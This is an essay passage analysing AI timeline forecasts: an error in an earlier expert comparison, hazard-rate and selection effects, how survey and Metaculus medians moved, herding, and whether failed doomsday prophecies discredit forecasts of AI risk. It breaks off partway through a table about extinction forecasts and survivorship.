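Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waits these predicted were similar to those in the whole collection, so they inferred that recent forecasters might be repeating their predecessors' errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a mistake in this reasoning. Predictions of short waits fail first, so the failed predictions are not a fair sample of the old ones.

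Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predicted dates have passed without AI. The last column shows what people would have to predict in 2010 for all the predictions together to have the same distribution of distances as the failed ones.

| Predicted wait | Old predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 | New predictions needed for a match |
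|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A match would therefore mean that forecasters had begun to predict shorter waits. If their habits had not changed, the failed predictions would have shorter waits than the rest. With only 15 failures, any difference would be hard to see on a graph.

### The misread column

The 2012 paper found that experts and non-experts predicted AI at almost the same distances, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts choosing dates 16 to 25 years away. This suggested that expertise in AI did not help people predict when it would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding in its summary of the earlier results.

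*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had one for how the person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible answers. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. It seems to have meant either that an expert gave no further reasons or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert.

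Brooks, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. The non-experts included Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, and the experts included the journalist Brad Darrach. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then regrouped the edited data by what people actually did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
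|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a clear tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The evidence for the AI researchers is thin, because 27 per cent of their predictions fell in that range, and 23 per cent would have done so if longer waits were predicted less often, following an exponential curve with a median of 30 years.

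The groups are also very small. The percentages would fit about 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others. With groups of that size, 54 per cent would be seven people, 13 per cent would be one, and the gap between the two kinds of researcher could be chance. However, the medians differ in the same direction. Among predictions since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

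The correction removes the evidence that experts predict the same dates as everyone else, but doesn't show that experts are more accurate. It doesn't affect the overall cluster at 16 to 25 years, because that count didn't depend on the misread column.

### Has the distance stayed the same?

If the predicted date of AI recedes as time passes, forecasts from different decades should put it about the same number of years away. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes some famous examples that fit. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would do any human work within 20 years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave 2010 as the date, 22 years away. But the timeline also includes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, 35 years away. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* concludes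 from histories of the field that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers expected success within a couple of decades.

AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that their distances were distributed similarly. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its distance was 0.13. It would be zero if distances showed no trend over time and −1 if everyone kept predicting the same date. But most of the predictions came from a single period of ten or twenty years, which is too short to reveal a long-run trend.

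The six statements from before 1980 were more optimistic. The median for the whole collection was 30 years, and all six put AI closer than that, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

A larger poll from the same period contradicts them. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled people working in or close to machine intelligence, and he published the results in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports 67 participants, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63. The participants' answers on human-level AI were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since.

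The poll seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 might have preferred 35. Even so, Grace argues that researchers did not say "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth workshop. The median answer implied a date of 2022, which passed without human-level AI, so only the roughly one-third who answered "more than 50 years" could still be right.

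The distance has not stayed constant for everyone since then. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070, 52 years away, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His dates since have been much nearer.

### What would a constant distance prove?

Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away can be correct if the hazard rate is constant, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. At 3.5 per cent a year, for example, the median wait is always about 20 years, so a forecaster who knew the rate would correctly say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. There would be about a 9 per cent chance that AI still hadn't arrived 70 years after 1956, so a wait that long wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

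The table gives the median wait for four forecasters who reason correctly from different assumptions.

| Assumption | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant hazard of 3.5% a year | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Unknown constant hazard, using Laplace's rule from 1956 | 5 years | 25 years | 45 years | 65 years |
| 90% chance of arrival in 1960–2060, every year equally likely | 56 years | 46 years | 36 years | 26 years |
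| Work on a fixed schedule ending in 2040 | 80 years | 60 years | 40 years | 20 years |

Only the forecaster in the last row should keep the same date. In the second row, the wait grows because each year without the event suggests that the hazard is lower than it seemed. In the third, the wait shrinks by ten years for every twenty that pass, so the date moves from 2016 to 2046.

The third forecaster is like someone searching for a thing that may not be there. Falk, Lipson and Konold studied such searches, about which people's intuitions are often wrong, in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. As years pass without AI, the forecaster's estimate of the chance that it will ever arrive falls from 90 per cent in 1960 to 78 per cent in 2020. The estimated chance that it will arrive in the next ten years rises from 9 to 20 per cent over the same period, because fewer years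 are left in which it could. The two changes do not contradict each other.

A constant distance is a fault only if the evidence should have changed it. Nobody knew the hazard rate for AI, so the failure to build it should by itself have made forecasters push the date further away, as in the second row. Progress should have brought the date closer. A steady "twenty years" could mean that these two effects roughly cancelled out, or that forecasters ignored both. AI Impacts treats the similarity over time as some evidence that forecasters were not responding to changes around them, but adds that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because under some reasonable starting assumptions the distance stays the same as time passes.

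The reason behind a prediction helps to separate these cases. Some forecasters argued that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power, and estimated when that would happen from the steady improvement of chips. This ties the prediction to a nearly fixed schedule. If the computers arrive on time and the AI does not, the forecaster can't just add another 20 years, because the assumption that processing power is enough was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala object that such forecasters often didn't show that AI could be built without new ideas, whose arrival is much harder to predict.

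Testing for the fault would require repeated predictions by the same people, along with their reasons. The MIRI collection has few of these and mostly contains predictions by different people at different times, so it can't show whether anyone kept postponing a date.

### Who makes a public prediction?

Public predictions could also cluster even if every forecaster is sincere, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. Suppose that opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 years away, and that the chance of someone publishing a prediction halves for every 20 years further away the predicted date is. The median opinion is then 50 years, but the median published prediction is 19. The share between 15 and 25 years rises from 10 per cent of opinions to 18 per cent of published predictions. The same would happen in every decade, so the predicted dates would keep moving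 back even though nobody had chosen a convenient one.

In this example, the shortest predictions would be the most common, so there would be no peak at 20 years. A peak would appear if few people had reason to think AI was only five years away, which was probably true for most of the period. The example shows that selection can account for much of the pattern, though not necessarily all of it.

Surveys reduce this problem because they also reach people who would not have made an announcement. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. In about half of the comparisons, the surveys gave later dates, typically by about ten years and at most by 23. The others gave roughly the same dates, including one survey of AGI researchers whose median was two years earlier than in the public statements. The groups matched only approximately, but the overall tendency toward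 later dates in surveys is what selection would produce.

All six public statements from before 1980 predicted AI in less than 30 years, while the median in Michie's 1970s poll was 50 years. This may be partly because some of the statements date from the more hopeful 1950s and 1960s. The collection also includes only predictions with dates, and Armstrong notes that sceptics in the early days of computing often said AI was impossible. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", so the collection's predictions more than 50 years ahead all date from the 1990s or later, even if doubts about AI were just as common earlier.

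Selection also affects comparisons between professions. People who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of building it, so the earlier dates AGI researchers predict don't show that working on AGI makes people optimistic, or that the researchers know something others don't.

The collection contains only a small part of the predictions people have made. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate by AI Impacts that around 1,300 had been made publicly by 2018, counting both individual statements and larger surveys. Forecasters who read one another may give similar dates, as with the overlapping lists of milestones, so even 1,300 predictions would represent far fewer independent judgements.

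## Why do forecasters' AI dates move?

Repeated forecasts on the same question show how predictions change over time, which the MIRI collection can't. Recent dates have moved in different directions. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came 18 years closer between 2022 and 2024. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the date for a weaker kind of AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026.

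### What each forecast is about

AI Impacts asks separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. Portfolio gives the median HLMI date as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, although the paper on the 2023 survey implies 2060 for 2022. In the latest answers, collected in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median wait for HLMI was 18 years, down from 45 in 2016.

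Metaculus's "weakly general AI" is a much easier target. A single system has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A stricter Metaculus question also requires the system to assemble a model car. In July 2026, the median forecast for that question was October 2032.

Kokotajlo forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. In April 2026 he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Automated coding would normally come before such an explosion, so his date for the coder has presumably moved earlier too.

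*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, whom researchers choose for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

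The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional, which makes it look earlier than it is. They give the condition an 80 per cent chance of being met, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, roughly 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent some years later.

| Source and event | Earlier medians | Latest median found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
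| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | – | 2050, if before 2100 (April–May 2026) |

### How much news does a revision need?

A shift of 13 years sounds much larger than one of 16 months, but the number of years is a poor measure of how far an opinion has changed. Suppose that a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate and has a median wait of w₀ years. The chance of arrival within a shorter time w₁ is then

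1 − 2^(−w₁/w₀)

If news makes w₁ the new median, that chance rises to 50 per cent. By Bayes's rule, the news must be

1/(2^(w₁/w₀) − 1)

times as likely if the event arrives within w₁ years as if it doesn't.

| Revision | Wait before | Wait after | Strength of news needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 38 years | 24 years | 1.8 |
| Full automation of labour, 2022 to 2023 | 142 years | 93 years | 1.7 |
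| HLMI, 2023 to 2024 | 24 years | 18 years | 1.5 |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder, April 2026 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 |
| Weakly general AI, August 2025 to July 2026 | 20 months | 25 months | 0.7 |

This comparison assumes a constant hazard, which these forecasters may not believe in. Under that assumption, Kokotajlo's shift of about 16 months needed slightly stronger evidence than the survey's shift of 13 years, but news only twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other would justify either. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could easily have been that informative.

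Most of the delay on Metaculus would be expected even if nothing had happened. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard and a median wait of 20 months in August 2025 would still give a median wait of 20 months in July 2026, which moves the median date to March 2028. Some of the remaining five months of delay may reflect doubt that anyone will arrange all four tests for a single system. Over a longer period, however, Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's AGI criteria shortened from 50 years to five.

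### Framing and changed definitions

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour were 69 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether researchers really expect society to have machines that can do every task and leave them largely unused for generations.

More likely, the questions about occupations and tasks bring different things to mind. People who answer about occupations first consider particular jobs, including surgeon, AI researcher and whichever job they think machines will take over last. They can easily think of reasons why one of these would be hard to automate. The question about "every task" comes with no such list, so people may instead imagine a generally capable machine and estimate when it will arrive. The list could make people more careful or just draw their attention to the hardest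 cases, so it is unclear which answer is better.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2019 survey that *Forecasting AI Progress* reports, people asked to name the year for a given probability predicted waits 57 per cent shorter than people asked for the probability for a given year. AI Impacts found the same kind of gap in its own surveys.

Question framing casts doubt on the dates themselves, but it can't easily explain why they moved. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers ask almost identical questions in every round and assign the versions at random. Both forecast waits also fell by about half between 2022 and 2024, from 38 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 years to 74 for full automation.

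Comparing a source's dates can mislead when its definition has changed. The 2016 survey used AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, but the 2019 survey asked most people about machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That lower bar should have produced an earlier date, but the medians were 2058 and 2060 respectively. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress, which offset the change in definition. They may also have paid little attention to the definition, which would make all such dates less informative.

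In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using an even looser definition, under which AGI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent thought it already existed and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52.4 per cent also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These shares overlap by at least 18 percentage points, so some respondents must expect the breakthrough within five years or think AGI already exists without it. The poll is too small to show a trend, and if it were plotted after AI Impacts' date of 2042, the sharp drop in the expected wait would come partly from the change in definition.

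The wording of a published result can also change. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out the difference, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* records the institute's correction. Some summaries, such as Wladawsky-Berger (2025), still give the uncorrected version.

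Experts with very different beliefs can give the same expected share of 23 per cent. One might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so see no chance of a majority. Another might see a 46 per cent chance that exactly half will choose it and a 54 per cent chance that nobody will.

### Are the same people changing their minds?

A survey's median can move because researchers learn something or because different researchers answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* is the only survey here that asked the same people again. It contacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and matched the old and new forecasts of 49 of them.

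Among the researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, the median date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the change could be chance. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave almost the same date as the full 2016 sample, but that similarity doesn't show that individual researchers' opinions were stable.

Other answers in the same survey did respond to events. The median date for an AI system writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which the researchers suggest was because of new language models. Forecasters seem to have learned from this progress, since the forecast that moved most was close to the technology that had improved. But people who thought machines would write bestsellers 25 years sooner did not expect human-level AI any sooner, so they must have thought that writing novels revealed little about the other abilities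 it would need.

Nobody has published a similar comparison for the large shift between 2022 and 2023, when the survey also changed its sample. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its invitations from authors at two machine-learning conferences to authors at six conferences and journals, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The organisers say the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, but this does not show whether the change in sample affected the dates.

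An older poll shows how much the answers can depend on who is asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median for a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
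| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All together | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The combined median, 2040, is the same as that of the AGI group, which was the largest and the most willing to answer. The average of the four group medians is 2047. The poll also makes the recent change in forecasts look less like a steady trend, because its combined median is two years earlier than the 2042 from AI Impacts' latest survey. However, the poll used an easier definition, and its respondents were not a comparable sample.

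The latest AI Impacts survey probably leans the other way. Only 10 per cent of invited researchers replied, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. People who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and in 2023 they were less likely to respond. Correcting for either gap would probably make the median earlier. Learning could still be the main cause of the shift, because the date moved by five years between the 2023 and 2024 surveys even though both drew on the same six sources.

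### Shared inputs and herding

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are only partly independent of one another. Sarma and colleagues describe them as independent, and argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because all of them show it. But AI 2027's model uses METR's time horizons, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict them, and anyone forecasting on Metaculus can look them up. If METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, all these forecasts will be too early.

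Adding more people doesn't remove a shared error. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the latest survey are worth about ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, because that would require many AGI forecasts whose outcomes are known.

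Herding differs from sharing an input because forecasters respond to one another's conclusions rather than to the same evidence. Later forecasts can seem to confirm earlier ones when they partly copy them. Suppose forecasters publish in turn, and each reports a figure halfway between their own opinion and the average published so far. After ten forecasts, the first person's opinion makes up 35 per cent of the average instead of 10 per cent. After a hundred, it still makes up 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

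Forecasters have many chances to copy one another. Metaculus shows its users the community's forecast, and Kokotajlo's revisions get wide attention. AI Impacts' invitations link to its previous surveys, so a respondent can look up the last median before answering. The organisers discuss these links because they might reveal that the survey asks about extinction. The links could also anchor respondents to the dates in those surveys, which would slow the median's movement rather than cause it.

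Experts disagree widely, which is some evidence against strong herding. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the most optimistic quarter of experts thought AI-discovered drugs would make up 50 per cent of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter said 10 per cent. However, forecasters in rival camps could copy others in their own camp without the camps moving closer together.

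The timing of answers could show whether forecasters are responding to the same data or herding. METR updated its chart on 8 May 2026, while the institute's survey was still open. If METR's data drive the panel's dates, people who answered after the update should have given earlier dates than similar people who answered before it. If forecasters are herding, their dates should move after a well-known forecaster's announcement in a week with no new data. An experiment would be a better test. AI Impacts already assigns questions at random, so it could show last year's median to half of its respondents and measure how far their answers move towards it.

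A run of revisions in one direction is another warning sign. If a forecaster expects to give AGI by 2040 a higher probability next year, they already have a reason to raise it today, so a well-informed forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier three times in a row, but three changes in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time.

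### Do the laboratories have better information or stronger motives?

According to Wladawsky-Berger, the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert on the institute's panel. These leaders benefit when investors think AGI is near, but they also see models before the public does. People who expect AGI soon are probably also more likely to lead such companies, just as they are more likely to become AGI researchers.

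Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, a view that people would not adopt merely to promote their employer.

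Forecasts by former employees can partly test whether financial interest produces early dates. If it does, people should give later dates after they leave and have nothing more to gain. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still gives early dates, so he probably isn't motivated by a wish to raise the company's value. But he is only one person, and he may have new reasons to favour early dates because he is now best known for AI 2027. Private information, by contrast, should make laboratory staff more accurate than outsiders about the next year's models, which anyone could check if both groups recorded their forecasts in advance.

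### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on short-term questions that have resolved. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results still suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

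The panel's forecasts of METR's 80 per cent time horizon show a possible source of such an error. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Even odds of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours around September 2027. The experts' answer of 2030 implies that growth will slow in 2027 to one doubling about every two and a half years. They may have a reason to expect that, such as limits on spending. But people would give the same answer if they extrapolated a trend for a few months and then relied on a general feeling that large changes take a long time.

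Beating benchmark forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems that AGI will also come sooner than experts think, because a benchmark contains only tasks that someone can write down and score. The institute's definition of AGI requires it to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does so. Systems could beat every benchmark forecast and still spend decades failing at a few jobs that depend on judgement. The researchers in 2019 seem to have reasoned this way when they brought forward their date for the bestselling novel but not for human-level AI.

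The benchmark results are also correlated, because a single surprise, such as the success of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, can make many forecasts too low in the same year. Counting each low forecast as a separate failure would be a mistake, and the next surprise could be a slowdown.

Forecasts of AGI will remain hard to score for years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that their version of HLMI would exist by 2022. It didn't, but that result favours a forecaster who had said 1 per cent over one who had said 10 per cent by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Benchmark questions resolve every few months, so forecasters can learn from them much faster. The superforecasters may have done so. In 2022 their Olympiad forecasts were further off than the experts', and by 2026 they expected both the 8-hour horizon and AGI sooner than the experts did.

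## Do failed doomsdays discredit the next one?

Hardly any AGI forecasts can be scored yet, but forecasts of the end of the world have a long record, and every one whose date has passed was wrong. Many people conclude that the next doomsday forecast deserves a very low probability, whatever reasons its author gives.

### A perfect record of failure

The argument that failed doomsdays discredit the next one is strongest if past forecasters reasoned well. *On AI Doom*, a blog post that disputes the argument, grants that it would be rational if every generation had a well-reasoned case for expecting the end and every generation was wrong. A well-reasoned case would then be poor evidence, and people could discount the current one without finding the mistake in it. The post quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who said that earlier prophets of decline had spoken "with just as much apparent reason".

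The LessWrong user taw made this argument using reference classes in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. The post puts the singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and describes that class as huge, with a "consistent 0% success rate". It treats cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, as one more promise of eternal life. Readers who thought either idea probable could try to find a class in which such things usually succeed, but taw doubted that they would.

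The programmer Maciej Cegłowski later applied similar reasoning to the risk from AI. According to MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), he compared worry about AI to millenarianism, the belief that the world is about to change radically, which has a long and mostly unsuccessful history. His main concern, however, was that fear of distant dangers might distract people from the misuse of AI in the near term.

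Twitter users shared a much weaker version in 2024, implying that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. One false alarm shows only that some alarms are false, and people have also worried too little about real dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned many of them. To get a probability from such examples, you would need to know how often alarms are false and how often people ignore real dangers, and nobody has counted. The same objection applies to people who warn about AI by citing Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. taw's argument is better than either because it relies on a whole class of cases instead of one convenient example.

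### How the class sets the number

taw listed no cases, so any count is illustrative. If the class contains 200 failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent. A narrower class might include only forecasts that somebody calculated from data. The doomsday equation, Ehrlich's famine and the three expired hyperbolas through METR's time horizons would make five failures. The rule then gives 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent, which is nearly thirty times as high.

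Both counts depend on what is treated as a separate failure. The three hyperbolas come from one blog post and differ only in a single constant. Counting them as one failure leaves three in the class and raises the chance to 20 per cent. In the broad class, Leland Jensen, who led a small Baha'i splinter group, set twenty dates between 1980 and 1995 for Armageddon or lesser disasters. If each date counts separately, he accounts for a tenth of the 200 failures.

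With the lower starting points that Davidson's version of the rule allows, the class matters much less:

| Chance given to the first prediction | After 5 failures | After 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 14% | 0.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.95% | 0.33% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The record therefore matters most to a person who would otherwise have believed every second prophet.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014). In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical methods can reduce this problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual probability. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30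 per cent chance, but there is no comparable series of outcomes for the end of the world.

A reference class therefore needs a justification beyond a shared label. Roko, one of the first people to reply to taw, suggested that reference classes work because things that look alike often share hidden features that determine what happens to them. On this view, the broad class is suitable if the 200 predictions failed because people tend to think their own time is decisive, and if the new forecast comes from the same tendency. It is unsuitable if they failed because they relied on visions or scripture and the new forecast doesn't. Predictions in the narrow class probably failed because they extended a trend after the conditions behind it had changed. That is a good reason to distrust the next fitted curve, but a poor reason to distrust a forecast that doesn't use one.

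The replies about cryonics show how easily the boundary of a reference class can change. One commenter proposed grouping cryonics with successful techniques, such as heart transplants and resuscitation, that reverse what doctors once considered irreversible death. The same commenter then objected that these involve the heart, which is a pump, while cryonics has to preserve the information in a brain. Another suggested comparing it to people who had recovered after drowning in icy water. Each suggestion depends on a belief about what makes revival possible.

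*On AI Doom* instead limits the class to scientifically serious fears of human extinction, which it says began with nuclear weapons. That class covers only about eighty years and has few members, so excluding the prophets also excludes most of the evidence. Anyone choosing between these classes has to judge which similarities matter by thinking about the details. *Multitudinous outside views* concludes that if the choice is subjective, forecasting starts to look like "inside-views all the way down".

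### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, answered taw in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted that the outside view works for everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

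Yudkowsky argued that past cases are a good guide to tasks such as shopping because there are many of them, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces are at work each time. In his view, an AI that improves itself meets none of these conditions. He thought an experiment on shopping couldn't show that people should stop considering arguments about such an AI once they had grouped it with past cases.

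He called the alternative "reference class tennis", in which each person answers the other's reference class with a different one. taw compared the singularity to beliefs in a new world, which suggests that nothing will happen. Hanson compared it to past jumps in economic growth, which suggests another jump. Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, which suggests something far more drastic. Whichever class matches the outcome will look obvious afterwards, but that doesn't help anyone choose one beforehand.

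Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw outside and inside views as the ends of a scale. Outside views rely on surface features that people have often found useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine how well others had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a reasonable request, because arguments about mechanisms can also have a track record.

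Yudkowsky also complained that taw's rule amounted to saying that nothing ever happens for the first time. By 1900, every attempt to build a powered aeroplane had failed, and so had every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. Judged by that record alone, the two projects had the same chance of success, but people who knew that birds fly and that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion could already have told them apart.

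The commenters then argued about how well the outside view predicts events over decades. Larks pointed out that people have repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, but it has continued at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky suspected that Larks had picked favourable examples, and offered nuclear weapons, flight, the moon landing and the Internet as counterexamples. Larks replied that none of these had changed the trend in growth. Both can be right, because Yudkowsky was looking for new inventions and Larks for changes in the growth rate.

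Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including reference classes, extrapolated trends, expert surveys, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class, and thought the rest benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He still recommended reference classes, but wanted people to name the method they were using instead of calling it an outside view. One reviewer thought banning the term went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and preferred to ask speakers what they mean.

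Kokotajlo's distinction between reference classes and analogies weakens taw's argument. He describes an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, which may have few cases and loose similarities. A class with no list of members and no rule for admitting them is closer to an analogy. It can still be a reason for caution, but it can't support a figure such as 0.5 per cent.

### Everyone can claim an exception

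But if nobody has to accept a reference class, any forecaster can call the new case unique. Von Foerster and his students did this in 1960 when they exempted humans from the limits that crowding puts on other species. Hanson warned readers to expect similar claims about the next great change, and reminded them that people had said the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy. Most of the 200 forecasters in the broad class could also have called their own cases unique.

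The best argument for starting from the record of past predictions is that a clever person can make a plausible case for almost anything. An outsider often can't find the error in such a case, but can see how earlier ones turned out.

A forecaster who claims to be an exception is more convincing if they name a feature that the failed forecasts lacked and show that forecasts with this feature have done better. Using data isn't enough, because the doomsday equation used data too.

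The forecast "AI will destroy civilisation by 2035" combines the claim that sufficiently capable systems will exist by then with the claim that they would destroy civilisation. The first is an ordinary technology forecast, and failed doomsday predictions are almost no evidence about it. Such forecasts have sometimes given dates that were too late, as the experts' forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad did. The second claim has no comparable record, so it depends on reasoning about how such systems would behave. The warning about plausible arguments applies most strongly to that reasoning.

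### What survivors can count

If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Survivors therefore find that every past forecast of extinction failed, however dangerous their world has been.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where extinction forecasts are always wrong, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each forecast has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Forecasters on each planet name ten dates.

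| | Safe planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
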